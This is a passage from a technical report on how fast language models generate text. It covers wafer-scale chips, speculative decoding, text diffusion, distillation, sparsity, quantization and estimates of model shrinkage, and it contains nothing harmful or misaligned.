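| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 2 | 4 |

A thousand LP30s fill about four LPX racks. Moving attention to GPUs doesn't reduce the number of chips much, because most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are in the feedforward layers.

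Twelve wafers hold 528 GB, which leaves 28 GB for KV caches. If the model needs 70 kilobytes per token of context, as DeepSeek-V3 does, a request with 128,000 tokens takes up 9 GB, so the twelve wafers can serve three at once. Serving 100 would take 32 wafers. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, enough for more than 2,000 requests, though it would serve them far more slowly.

Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model with 1.6 trillion weights, needs at least 20 wafers for a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Those 40 wafers cost over $20 million, which a provider has to pay before serving any customers, and draw about a megawatt.

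Providers can save space on the wafers by offering shorter contexts. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol's context on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens instead of a million. Providers can also move idle KV caches to ordinary server memory.

Since November, Cerebras has used AMD GPUs for prefill on one of its public services, which leaves the wafers free for decode. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that this gave five times the throughput per megawatt at the same output speed on gpt-oss-120B. The result comes from the vendor and covers one fairly small model. A buyer of such a mixed system also has to choose the ratio of prefill to decode hardware in advance, while the owner of a GPU cluster can change it as customers' usage changes.

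### Why so much bandwidth brought so little speed in 2024

Groq's chips had 24 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, but its service was only two to three times as fast in 2024, as Erdil's cube-root rule predicts. The gain was smaller because extra bandwidth doesn't speed up communication between chips. Groq also could do little to reduce this communication by using fewer chips. Each chip has 230 MB of memory (The Cryptonomist, 2026), so Llama 3 70B needs at least 305 of them even at one byte per weight.

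Cerebras started with a similar lead. When its service opened in August 2024, it ran Llama 3.1 70B three times as fast as the best Nvidia system had run the previous version of the model that April, although its wafer had more than 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. By the end of October, the speed on the same wafers had more than quadrupled, so much of the early shortfall was due to software. Later that year, Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 405B, which it said was 12 times the best GPU result.

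Since then Groq's links have improved more than its memory. An LP30 reads about 156 TB a second, roughly twice as much as the first chip. By the cube-root rule, that would raise the speed by only 25%. The short transfer delay and the overlap of transfers with arithmetic probably account for most of the remaining gain.

GPUs have become faster too, so the advantage of special chips depends heavily on what they are compared with. Cerebras claims that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems, but The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that the claim is based on gpt-oss-120B and unnamed GPU systems. The CS-4's speed of 4,400 tokens a second implies that those systems run at about 150. TileRT has reached 494 tokens a second on eight GPUs with GLM-5, a larger model, and the CS-4 is about nine times as fast as that.

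The gap is smaller still for flagship models. OpenAI's Ultrafast tiers run at up to eight times the standard speed on Nvidia GPUs and up to 14 times on Cerebras chips. The two tiers run different models with different standard speeds, so comparing these multiples gives only a rough estimate of the gap.

Comparing bandwidth chip by chip is misleading because nobody runs a flagship model on one GPU. Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but a WSE-3 Turbo has 27 times the bandwidth of a full Vera Rubin rack.

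### A one-time jump or continuing growth

Successive Cerebras chips show how fast the hardware improves after the move to SRAM. The figures for the first two wafers come from AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*.

| Chip | Year | SRAM | Bandwidth per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-1 | 2019 | 18 GB | 9 PB |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 2021 | 40 GB | 20 PB |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 2024 | 44 GB | 21 PB |
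| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 2026 | 44 GB | 43 PB |
| Groq, first generation | 2020 | 0.23 GB | 0.08 PB |
| Groq LP30 | 2026 | 0.5 GB | 0.16 PB |

Bandwidth grew by about 25% a year at Cerebras and 12% a year at Groq. Groq's rate is low partly because its second-generation chip failed. According to Huxiu, the chip worked alone, but the links between chips never reached their intended speed, and Groq couldn't mass-produce it.

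Memory capacity is the bigger obstacle for flagship models, and Cerebras has increased it by only 10% since 2021. The wafer is already full, so adding memory would leave less room for arithmetic circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras lays out the future of wafer-scale AI* (2026).

The latest doubling of bandwidth came from raising the clock on essentially the same chip from 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz, and the resulting WSE-3 Turbo draws nearly twice the power. Cerebras can't keep raising the clock this way. Generation speed on gpt-oss-120B rose only 47%, from 3,000 tokens a second in August 2025 (insideHPC, *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model*, 2025) to 4,400 a year later (StorageReview, *Cerebras CS-4*).

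Cerebras expects much faster progress. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Reuters that its systems would be four times as fast by the end of 2027, or about 2.8 times as fast each year. A new wafer is due in 2027, and the following generation should have DRAM stacked on top of the wafer. Groq's next chip, the LP40, is also supposed to get a new kind of memory. Stacking could ease the shortage of memory capacity, but neither company has yet shown that it works in a product. Taalas has only one generation of chips, too few to calculate a growth rate.

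The evidence so far fits a one-time jump in generation speed, followed by growth of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times a year. For flagship models, the jump is to about 7 to 14 times the speed of standard service, based on Cerebras's timing of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's advertised peak. A forecast that starts from an ordinary GPU service can include this jump once, at the date when enough of these chips are available, but a starting point of 750 tokens a second already includes it.

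## Producing several tokens per pass: speculative decoding and text diffusion

The GPU limits calculated earlier are limits on forward passes per second. They cap tokens per second at the same number only if each pass produces one token. Speculative decoding produces more tokens per pass without changing what the model is likely to write. Text diffusion produces far more, but it needs a different kind of model, and the best-documented one gives worse answers than the ordinary model it came from.

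### How speculative decoding works

When a GPU writes for a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights, so it could process several tokens in a pass almost as quickly as one. The difficulty is that the next few tokens don't exist yet. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proposed having a much smaller draft model guess them. Each round has four steps:

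1. The draft model writes g tokens one after another. The software records the probability q that the draft model gave each of them.
2. The main model processes all g tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probability p for each.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p ÷ q).
4. At the first rejection, the software throws away that token and everything after it. It then picks a replacement, giving each token in the vocabulary a chance proportional to max(0, p − q). If it has rejected nothing, it takes one extra token from the main model's probabilities.

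A round yields between 1 and g + 1 tokens, so the main model never needs more passes than it would in ordinary decoding.

The rule in steps 3 and 4 gives every token exactly the probability it has under the main model. Suppose only three tokens could come next:

| Next token | Main model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and accepted | Chosen as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
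| a | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| its | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model proposes "the" too often, so the software rejects "the" two out of every seven times it is proposed. This rejection happens in 20% of rounds, and the replacement is then equally likely to be "a" or "its".

The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the token comes from an accepted draft with probability q × min(1, p ÷ q), which is the smaller of p and q. The replacement step adds the shortfall, p − min(p, q), because the shortfalls across all tokens add up to the probability of a rejection. The token's total probability is therefore p, so a poor draft model slows generation without reducing the quality of the output.

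### How many tokens a pass yields

The acceptance rate, a, is the average chance that the software accepts a drafted token. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. A round always yields one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a<sup>2</sup>, and so on, if the chance is the same for every token and independent of the others. This gives

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a<sup>2</sup> + … + a<sup>g</sup> = (1 − a<sup>g+1</sup>) ÷ (1 − a).

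With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and drafts of four tokens, each main pass yields 3.36 tokens on average. If each draft step takes 5% as long as a main pass, drafting and checking four tokens takes as long as 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 main passes, so the speedup is 3.36 ÷ 1.2 = 2.8.

At this acceptance rate and draft speed, the speedup peaks at 3.09 with drafts of eight tokens. Even if drafting took no time and drafts could be any length, a pass couldn't yield more than 1 ÷ (1 − a) tokens on average, which is 5 here. An acceptance rate of 0.9 would double that limit to 10.

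Erdil's formula, (1 − a<sup>g</sup>) ÷ (1 − a), leaves out the extra token that a round yields when the software accepts the whole draft. In this example, it gives 2.95 tokens per pass instead of 3.36. Both formulas approach the same limit for very long drafts.

Leviathan and colleagues found acceptance rates between 0.5 and 0.9 when the draft model was about a hundredth of the main model's size. They tested the method on English-to-German translation with T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights. A draft model with 77 million weights had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made translation 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million weights had a higher acceptance rate, 0.82, but made translation only 1.7 times as fast, because each of its steps took 11% as long as a pass of the main model, compared with 2% for the smaller draft model. These figures are for always choosing the most likely token.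 When the software sampled at random from the model's probabilities, the smaller draft model's speedup fell to 2.6 times.

Small models are also slower drafters than their size suggests. In Erdil's simple formula for H100s, Llama 3 8B can run at most 966 passes a second and Llama 3 70B at most 234. A draft step by the 8B model therefore takes 24% as long as a pass by the 70B model, though the 8B model has only a ninth of the weights. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, drafting four tokens at a time makes generation 1.7 times as fast, raising the limit from 234 tokens a second to about 400. Erdil's fuller model gives a similar gain for this pair, 66% at a fixed cost per token. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the gain is about 100%.

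### Better draft models

A separate draft model has to run many layers in sequence and predict the text from scratch. Most newer drafters are instead small attachments that reuse the main model's intermediate results.

With multi-token prediction, developers build the drafter into the model. DeepSeek trained such a module together with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and a preview of Tencent's Hy4 also have one. Google's Gemma 4 26B writes 204 tokens a second on an H100 without multi-token prediction and 303 with it. A provider can also use the main model as its own drafter by skipping some of its layers or running it at lower precision (*Directly Maximizing On-policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding*, 2026).

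The EAGLE family of drafters predicts the main model's internal activations as well as its tokens. These drafters can produce a tree of alternatives, so the main model checks several continuations in one pass and keeps the longest acceptable one. EAGLE-2 adapts the tree's shape to the text. EAGLE-3 improved the training and needs only one layer, but it still drafts one token at a time. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) puts the practical limit for such methods at a speedup of two to three times.

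DFlash drafts a block of 16 tokens in a single pass. Because a longer draft doesn't need more passes, the drafter can have five layers and still be fast. Each layer receives information from the main model. Chen and colleagues report an average speedup of 4.9 times on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compared with about 2 times for EAGLE-3 when both methods checked the same number of tokens.

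A weakness of block drafting is that the drafter chooses each token without access to its choices for the other positions. If a reply could begin with "of course" or "no problem", the drafter may propose "of problem". *XPress* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a limit on how many tokens the main model will accept. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by adding a very small sequential step that adjusts each guess to fit the one before.

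DSpark also estimates the chance that each drafted token will be accepted, and sends fewer for checking when the servers are busy. On DeepSeek's live traffic, each V4-Flash user got text 60 to 85% faster than with the company's earlier multi-token prediction, at the same total throughput. This is probably the most useful result for estimating commercial speeds, since most others come from test machines. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with the same system, which drafts five tokens at a time.

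Published comparisons between drafters exaggerate the differences. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared four drafters whose reported speedups on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by as much as 4.6. Running the released versions under the same conditions reduced the gap to 2.84, and retraining the drafters on the same data reduced it to 1.53. After retraining, DFlash made Qwen3-8B about 3 times as fast across ten benchmarks, and EAGLE-3 made it about 2.5 times as fast. Block drafting was still faster, but by 20% rather than by a factor of more than two.

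Block drafting also takes time, though *LibraSpec* (2026) treats that time as negligible. In Zhou and colleagues' timings, a close variant of DFlash took 1.8 ms to draft a block, compared with 7 ms for a main pass of Qwen3-8B. Drafting should take a smaller share of the time with larger main models.

A commercial service's measured speed may already include some of these speedups, so multiplying by them without checking could count the same gain twice. Xiaomi's UltraSpeed service, for example, already uses DFlash to reach 1,000 tokens a second.

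### When speculative decoding stops helping

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. In the example with an acceptance rate of 0.8, the main model processes five tokens to produce 3.36, so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as in ordinary decoding. On a busy server, though, other users' requests could have used that capacity.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. With a tree of 60 drafted tokens, EAGLE-3 made a single request 1.9 times as fast. With 32 requests at once, the server ran at 0.6 times its speed without EAGLE-3. It was then checking 32 × 60 = 1,920 tokens per pass, while an H100 has no spare computing capacity beyond about 300 (the test used a newer GPU). DFlash's speedup fell from 2.4 times with one request to 1.6 times with 32.

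Shorter drafts keep more of their speedup under heavy load. With 64 simultaneous requests, Zhou and colleagues measured speedups of 1.43 to 1.50 times for DFlash and similar drafters when the main model checked eight tokens at a time. When it checked 16, the speedup fell to between 0.98 and 1.10 times, which is little or no gain.

Mixture-of-experts models behave differently because each drafted token may need experts that the main model would not otherwise have read. By the formula given earlier for DeepSeek R1, one token needs 3% of the experts and five tokens need 15%. This probably overstates the increase, since neighbouring tokens tend to share experts, but Chen and colleagues' measurements on a programming test show the effect. On Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, DFlash produced 8.1 tokens per pass but a speedup of only 3.5 for one user. On the dense Qwen3-8B, it produced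 6.5 tokens per pass and a speedup of 4.2. With 32 users, the mixture-of-experts model had the larger speedup, 3.1 compared with 2.4, presumably because a large batch needs most of the experts anyway.

Text that is hard to predict also reduces the gain. Zhou and colleagues split their ten benchmarks into two halves by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the main model is about the next token. Block drafters produced 5.7 tokens per pass on the more predictable half and 3.3 on the other. Doubling the draft from 8 to 16 tokens raised speed by up to 20% on the predictable half and by less than 3% on the other. The type of task is an unreliable guide to predictability, since the most and least predictable benchmarks were both about programming.

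A draft model can also match the main model poorly because it was trained on text unlike the text it is used on. Chen and colleagues trained a drafter for Qwen3.5-27B on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. In summarizing government reports, it produced 4.5 tokens per pass with 1,000 tokens of context but only 2.1 with 32,000. Further training on 1,600 long examples raised the figure at 32,000 tokens to 3.6. Coding agents often send more than 100,000 tokens, so they may not get the speedup measured on short questions.

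### A limit that better drafting can't remove

The cap of 1 ÷ (1 − a) depends on the draft model, so a better one raises it. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, proved a limit that holds even if drafting is free and the drafter has access to all of the main model's probabilities. If the main model can check P tokens in one pass without slowing down, the average number of tokens per pass is at most about

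(μ + μ<sub>2</sub>) ÷ μ<sup>2</sup> × ln P,

plus a constant. Here μ is the average entropy of the next token, and μ<sub>2</sub> is the average squared logarithm of its probability.

If μ is 1 and μ<sub>2</sub> is 2, the exact version of the formula gives a limit of 12 tokens per pass when P is 60 and 14 when P is 120. Every further doubling of the hardware's capacity adds two tokens, so faster chips will do little to raise the number of tokens per pass. The limit is lower for text with higher entropy.

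The proof assumes that uncertainty at one position is unrelated to uncertainty at the next, which Pankratov and Alistarh call unreasonable for language. It also covers only drafters that choose their guesses by a fixed rule. The original method samples its guesses at random, and a draft model with exactly the main model's probabilities would have every guess accepted, but nobody knows how to build one that needs much less compute. The logarithm is best read as a strong reason to expect diminishing returns.

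### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and corrects the whole block over several passes. Google released an open one, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google made it by retraining Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion weights for each token.

DiffusionGemma writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. In each pass, it predicts every position in the block from all the others. The software keeps the most confident predictions and replaces the rest with new random tokens, though later passes can still change the predictions it kept. The process stops when the predictions are confident and two passes in a row produce the same ones, or after 48 passes. The finished block goes into the KV cache, and the model starts on the next one.

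A block takes about 12 passes on average, plus one to store it, so each pass yields about 20 tokens. A pass takes 13.6 ms on an H100, compared with 4.9 ms for Gemma 4, partly because a block needs about 84 of the 128 experts in each layer instead of 8. One user then gets 19.74 ÷ 0.01356 ≈ 1,460 tokens a second, about seven times Gemma 4's 204.

Here too, generation is faster when the text is more predictable. The model averaged 1,866 tokens a second on school maths and 950 on competitive programming, where it needed more passes to finalise the text.

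The table compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 and with Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs. All of them reasoned before answering. The third column shows results for DiffusionGemma when it generates one token at a time, which it can still do with the same weights.

| Test (score out of 100) | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, one token at a time | Gemma 4 26B | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
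| AIME 2026, competition maths | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Natural2Code, Google's private programming test | 94.0 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 79.1 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

DiffusionGemma nearly matches Gemma 4 on easy questions but scores much lower on hard ones. On competition maths, most of the gap comes from generating tokens in parallel, since the same weights score 15 points higher when generating one token at a time. On LiveCodeBench, most of the gap comes from the retraining. Google's *DiffusionGemma* recommends ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

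Part of the loss may come from shorter reasoning. On seven of the tests, DiffusionGemma generated about 4,000 tokens per question and Gemma 4 about 7,200. At the speeds in the table, DiffusionGemma would take 2.7 seconds per question and Gemma 4 would take 24. DiffusionGemma therefore finishes about nine times as fast, because its output speed is five times as high and its output is shorter.

Mercury 2's results show that diffusion models can do well on hard maths and programming, but Inception Labs doesn't publish the model's size, so nobody outside the company can say whether an ordinary model of the same size would do better. Mercury 2 also scores much lower than Gemma 4 on Google's private test. Its speed of 600 tokens a second comes from Inception's public service, which runs on unknown hardware shared with other customers, so it can't be compared directly with DiffusionGemma's higher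 speed.

Diffusion, like speculative decoding, saves memory reads by doing more arithmetic, so it has the same problem when serving more users. Beyond about 32 simultaneous requests on one H100, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction produced more text in total than DiffusionGemma. Google had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma for large batches, so this threshold may change. For now, the method suits people who run a model on their own machine. Android Authority's *DiffusionGemma is Google's fastest AI yet* (2026) reports Google's figure of about 700 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, or 130 times the speed of silent reading.

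## Smaller models with the same ability: distillation, sparsity and quantization

Speculative decoding and text diffusion produce more tokens per forward pass. Developers can also reduce the computation or memory each pass needs. They can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), build a model that uses only some of its weights for each token (a mixture of experts), or store each weight in fewer bits (quantization). All of these change the model itself, so the extra speed is useful only if the model can still do the work.

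### Distillation

In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The simplest method is to have the teacher answer many questions and train the student on the answers. This requires only the teacher's text, so ordinary API access is enough.

Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information per token. Suppose the teacher gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "a" 0.3 and "its" 0.2. A written answer contains only the token that the software picked, while the probabilities also show that "a" was a reasonable choice. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) measures the student's error at each position by the KL divergence,

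sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's. A student that gives the three words 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an error of 0.09, and one that matches the teacher exactly has an error of zero. Training lowers the average error over the whole text.

In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token, so the training covers the mistakes the student actually makes. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used this method on three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of maths problems.

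| Model | Direct answers, before | Direct answers, after | With reasoning, before | With reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 0.6 billion weights | 4.8 | 32.8 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Student, 1.7 billion | 29.4 | 44.0 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| Student, 4 billion | 42.7 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 65.1 |
| Teacher, 8 billion | | 59.5 | | 85.7 |

Every student improved, but none matched the teacher. The largest student reached 92% of the teacher's score on direct answers and 76% with reasoning, yet by the inverse-square-root rule it should run only about 1.4 times as fast. Distillation mostly made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. After training, each student's average score on a single attempt was still below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training.

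During training, small student models that reasoned also became less likely to finish within the token limit. In the first five training steps, 58% of the smallest student's responses finished reasoning within the 7,168-token limit. In the next five, only 11% did. The teacher's scores favoured ending the reasoning almost only where the student already ended it, and the smallest student had rarely ended on a correct answer. The smallest student should write tokens about 3.7 times as fast as the teacher, but it would lose that advantage if it wrote 3.7 times as many.

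A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a student that averaged 41.6% on three maths competitions. A teacher that scored 60.5% raised the student's average to 56.6%, but a teacher that scored 71.1% raised it to only 49.4%. *SOD* (2026) found that a student with 0.6 billion weights did worse when its teacher had 14 billion weights instead of 4 billion, although a method that adjusts how much each step of the student's work counts fixed the problem.

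### Total and active weights

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights, called active weights, for each token. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total weights and 42 billion active ones, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Each token takes about 84 billion operations, about a nineteenth of what a dense model of the same total size would need.

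At half a byte per weight, the machine reads 21 GB of weights per token when serving one user, but nearly all 408 GB when serving a batch of a hundred requests. The number of active weights therefore determines the arithmetic per token at any load, and also the speed when there is only one user. The total number of weights determines how long a busy server spends reading them and how many chips the provider needs.

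Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February 2026, has 397 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active. Qwen3.6-27B, released that April, has 27 billion weights, all of them active. Alibaba Cloud reports that the newer model beat the older one on every major coding benchmark. It scored 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work (The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*).

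The newer model has one-fifteenth as many total weights as the older one, but 1.6 times as many active weights. If the inverse-square-root rule held for the weights that each pass reads, the older model would be about 1.3 times as fast for a lone user, and the newer one up to 3.8 times as fast on a busy server. These figures are rough because the rule comes from dense models. Anyone who quotes a shrinkage rate has to say whether it refers to total or active weights.

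Developers can also exploit sparsity inside a layer. For any given token, many of a layer's intermediate values can be zero, and the software can skip the weights that would multiply them. Luo et al. (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, trained a model with 2.4 billion weights in which 93.5% of the intermediate values were inactive. The model ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version, well short of the 15 times expected from the percentage alone.

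### Quantization

On a single device, halving the bits per weight roughly doubles the speed. For a large model spread over many GPUs, the cube-root rule for memory reading gives a factor of only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, a gain of 26%. Erdil's fuller model gives similar gains for Llama 3 70B on H100s:

| Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
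| 8 | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

The first halving increases speed by 19% and the second by 23%. The cost per token changes much more, falling by two-thirds between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. Speed can also increase by more than the rule predicts when rounding lets a model fit on one GPU or one server. Llama 3 70B, for example, needs 35 GB at 4 bits, less than half the memory of a single H100.

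Rounding from 16 bits to 8 seems to reduce quality only slightly. Alibaba says the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B performs nearly identically to the original, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*. This is the developer's own assessment, and users with unusual tasks still have reason to compare the two versions.

Very low precision is riskier. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that models can store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. If a model actually uses 3.6 bits per weight, the figure from one of those studies, rounding its weights to 3 bits must erase some of what it has stored.

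Quantization also can't go below 1 bit, as Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Going from 16 bits to 1 takes only four halvings, which together increase speed by a factor of 2.5 under the cube-root rule. A model that already runs at 4 bits can gain at most another factor of 1.6. A forecast can include these gains once, but it shouldn't extend them as an annual rate.

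### How fast models shrink at a fixed ability

The best-known estimate is the "densing law" of Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size ÷ actual size,

where the effective size is the number of weights that a reference model would need for the same score. A model of 4 billion weights that does as well as a reference model of 12 billion has a density of 3. To find effective sizes, they trained six reference models with between 5 million and 828 million weights. They fitted one curve from size to prediction error and another from prediction error to test scores, then read both backwards.

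Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version in Nature Machine Intelligence (2025) covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes “Densing Law”*. That works out as

2<sup>12/3.5</sup> ≈ 11 times a year.

At that rate, a model of 6.5 billion weights could match the scores of last year's 70-billion-weight model.

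This rate is probably too fast for most purposes. The trend follows only the record-holding models, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. Xiao and colleagues concede that test questions leak into training data and that some developers tune their models to the tests. Their reference models all have under a billion weights, so effective sizes in the tens of billions are extrapolated far beyond that range. The Tsinghua team also helps make MiniCPM, whose 4-billion-weight version is among the densest models in the ranking.

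The "Price of Progress" study gives a slower estimate, based on the prices of open models, of about a threefold improvement in inference efficiency a year. In related work, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separate this kind of gain into shrinkage, which is a fall in the active weights needed for a given score, and a fall in the cost per weight, which includes savings from methods such as speculative decoding.

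Byrnes accepts the threefold figure for inference but rejects two similar-looking estimates for training. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Byrnes thinks this mostly reflects the advantage over older networks of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. That advantage grows with scale, so training larger Transformers looks like progress even if nobody has improved the algorithm.

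The other estimate, about fourfold a year, comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Byrnes suspects that it counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its chip utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. That is a 1.5-fold improvement, but it is already included if the new chips were counted at full value.

Byrnes thinks most of the threefold gain in inference comes from distillation. As large models improve, developers can use them to train better small ones. He wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model, but his warning against multiplying these rates together is sound. If he is right about distillation, small models will keep improving at this pace only while developers keep building better large ones.

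Some of Xiao and colleagues' results seem to contradict him. They checked several models made by distilling a larger model or by pruning it (removing its less important weights). Only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its parent. But both findings can be true, because a model can be less dense than its parent and still beat last year's models of its own size.

The model size needed for a given ability has fallen quickly, though the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the most capable models by a year or less on several measures.

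### Converting shrinkage into speed

If the number of weights needed for a given ability falls by a factor of k each year, the inverse-square-root rule gives

speed gain per year = √k.

If the number of weights needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, speed would rise by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7 each year. After two years, a model with about 8 billion weights would do the work of a 70-billion-weight model and run three times as fast.

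The result depends strongly on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Speed gain per year |
|---|---|
| Weights fall threefold | 1.7 |
| Weights fall threefold, but the number of layers stays the same | 1.4 |
| Shrinkage and cheaper weights contribute equally to the threefold gain | 1.3 |
| Weights fall elevenfold, as in the densing law | 3.3 |
| Weights fall threefold, model runs on a single device | 3 |

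For models spread over many GPUs, 1.7 is best treated as an upper estimate, because it is calculated as if the whole threefold gain came from shrinking the models. Some of that gain comes from speculative decoding, quantization and better serving software, so a forecaster who adds those separately counts them twice.

The second row follows from Erdil's formula for top speed, in which the number of layers matters more than their width. A narrower model with the same number of layers needs just as many exchanges between GPUs. Fixed delays also take up a larger share of a small model's running time. Cutting only the active weights of a mixture-of-experts model adds little speed on a busy server.

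The densing-law row would apply only if the small models also matched the large ones on tasks beyond the five benchmarks. The last row applies to phones and home computers, where memory bandwidth sets the speed.

### Why flagships don't get this speed-up

A developer that can match last year's ability with a third of the weights can either sell a smaller, faster model or build a more capable one of the same size. For their flagship models, developers have mostly chosen greater ability, and have often made the models larger as well.

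Qwen's release list (2026) shows both choices. Between February and August 2026, Qwen's largest open model grew from 397 billion to 2.4 trillion total weights, and from 17 billion to 95 billion active weights. Both counts rose about sixfold. By the inverse-square-root rule, this makes the model about 2.4 times slower on the same hardware. Two days after releasing the 2.4-trillion-weight model, Qwen released one with 27 billion weights. Other developers are also making larger models. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a few weeks earlier, as the largest open model up to that time.

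OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their flagship models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in those models' speed comes from size. The 1.7 figure applies to a fixed level of ability and shouldn't be added to the growth in flagship speed. A company that needs only last year's quality can get the gain by switching to a smaller model, while one that always buys the best model mostly gets better answers instead.

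### When a small model matches the benchmark but not the ability

The most serious error in these estimates is treating equal scores on a few tests as equal ability. Qwen3.6-27B matches its larger predecessor at coding, but that is little evidence that it knows as much.

Li argues that reasoning can be compressed into a smaller model more than factual knowledge can. Better training can teach a small model a more efficient way to solve equations, but a fact such as the founding year of a provincial university has to take up space in the weights. To test this, he wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 100 open models, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If the densing law applied to these facts, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

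In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that Li's code scored small models more generously than his paper described. Correcting these problems cut his estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion, which suggests that the method can't reliably estimate the size of closed models. But Li's finding that recall at a fixed size had not improved held up in every check they ran. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover obscure facts, so Li has shown where it stops applying but hasn't disproved it.

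The loss can be large. In the original fit that Benjamin and Lawrence examined, each tenfold cut in weights lowers the score by about 15 points out of 100. That predicts a score about 17 points lower for Qwen3.6-27B than for the 397-billion-weight model, and the predicted gap nearly doubles without the generous scoring. Li finds that total weights predict factual knowledge better than active weights do, so a mixture of experts loses less. A developer can cut its active weights to save arithmetic and keep enough total weights to store facts, whereas distilling into a small dense model reduces both.

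Small models are not always narrow, though. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during a model's initial training helped more with unfamiliar text than with text like the training data. In one case, the distilled model became 0.3% worse at predicting familiar text but 1.6% better at predicting unfamiliar text, and 0.7% more accurate on other tasks.

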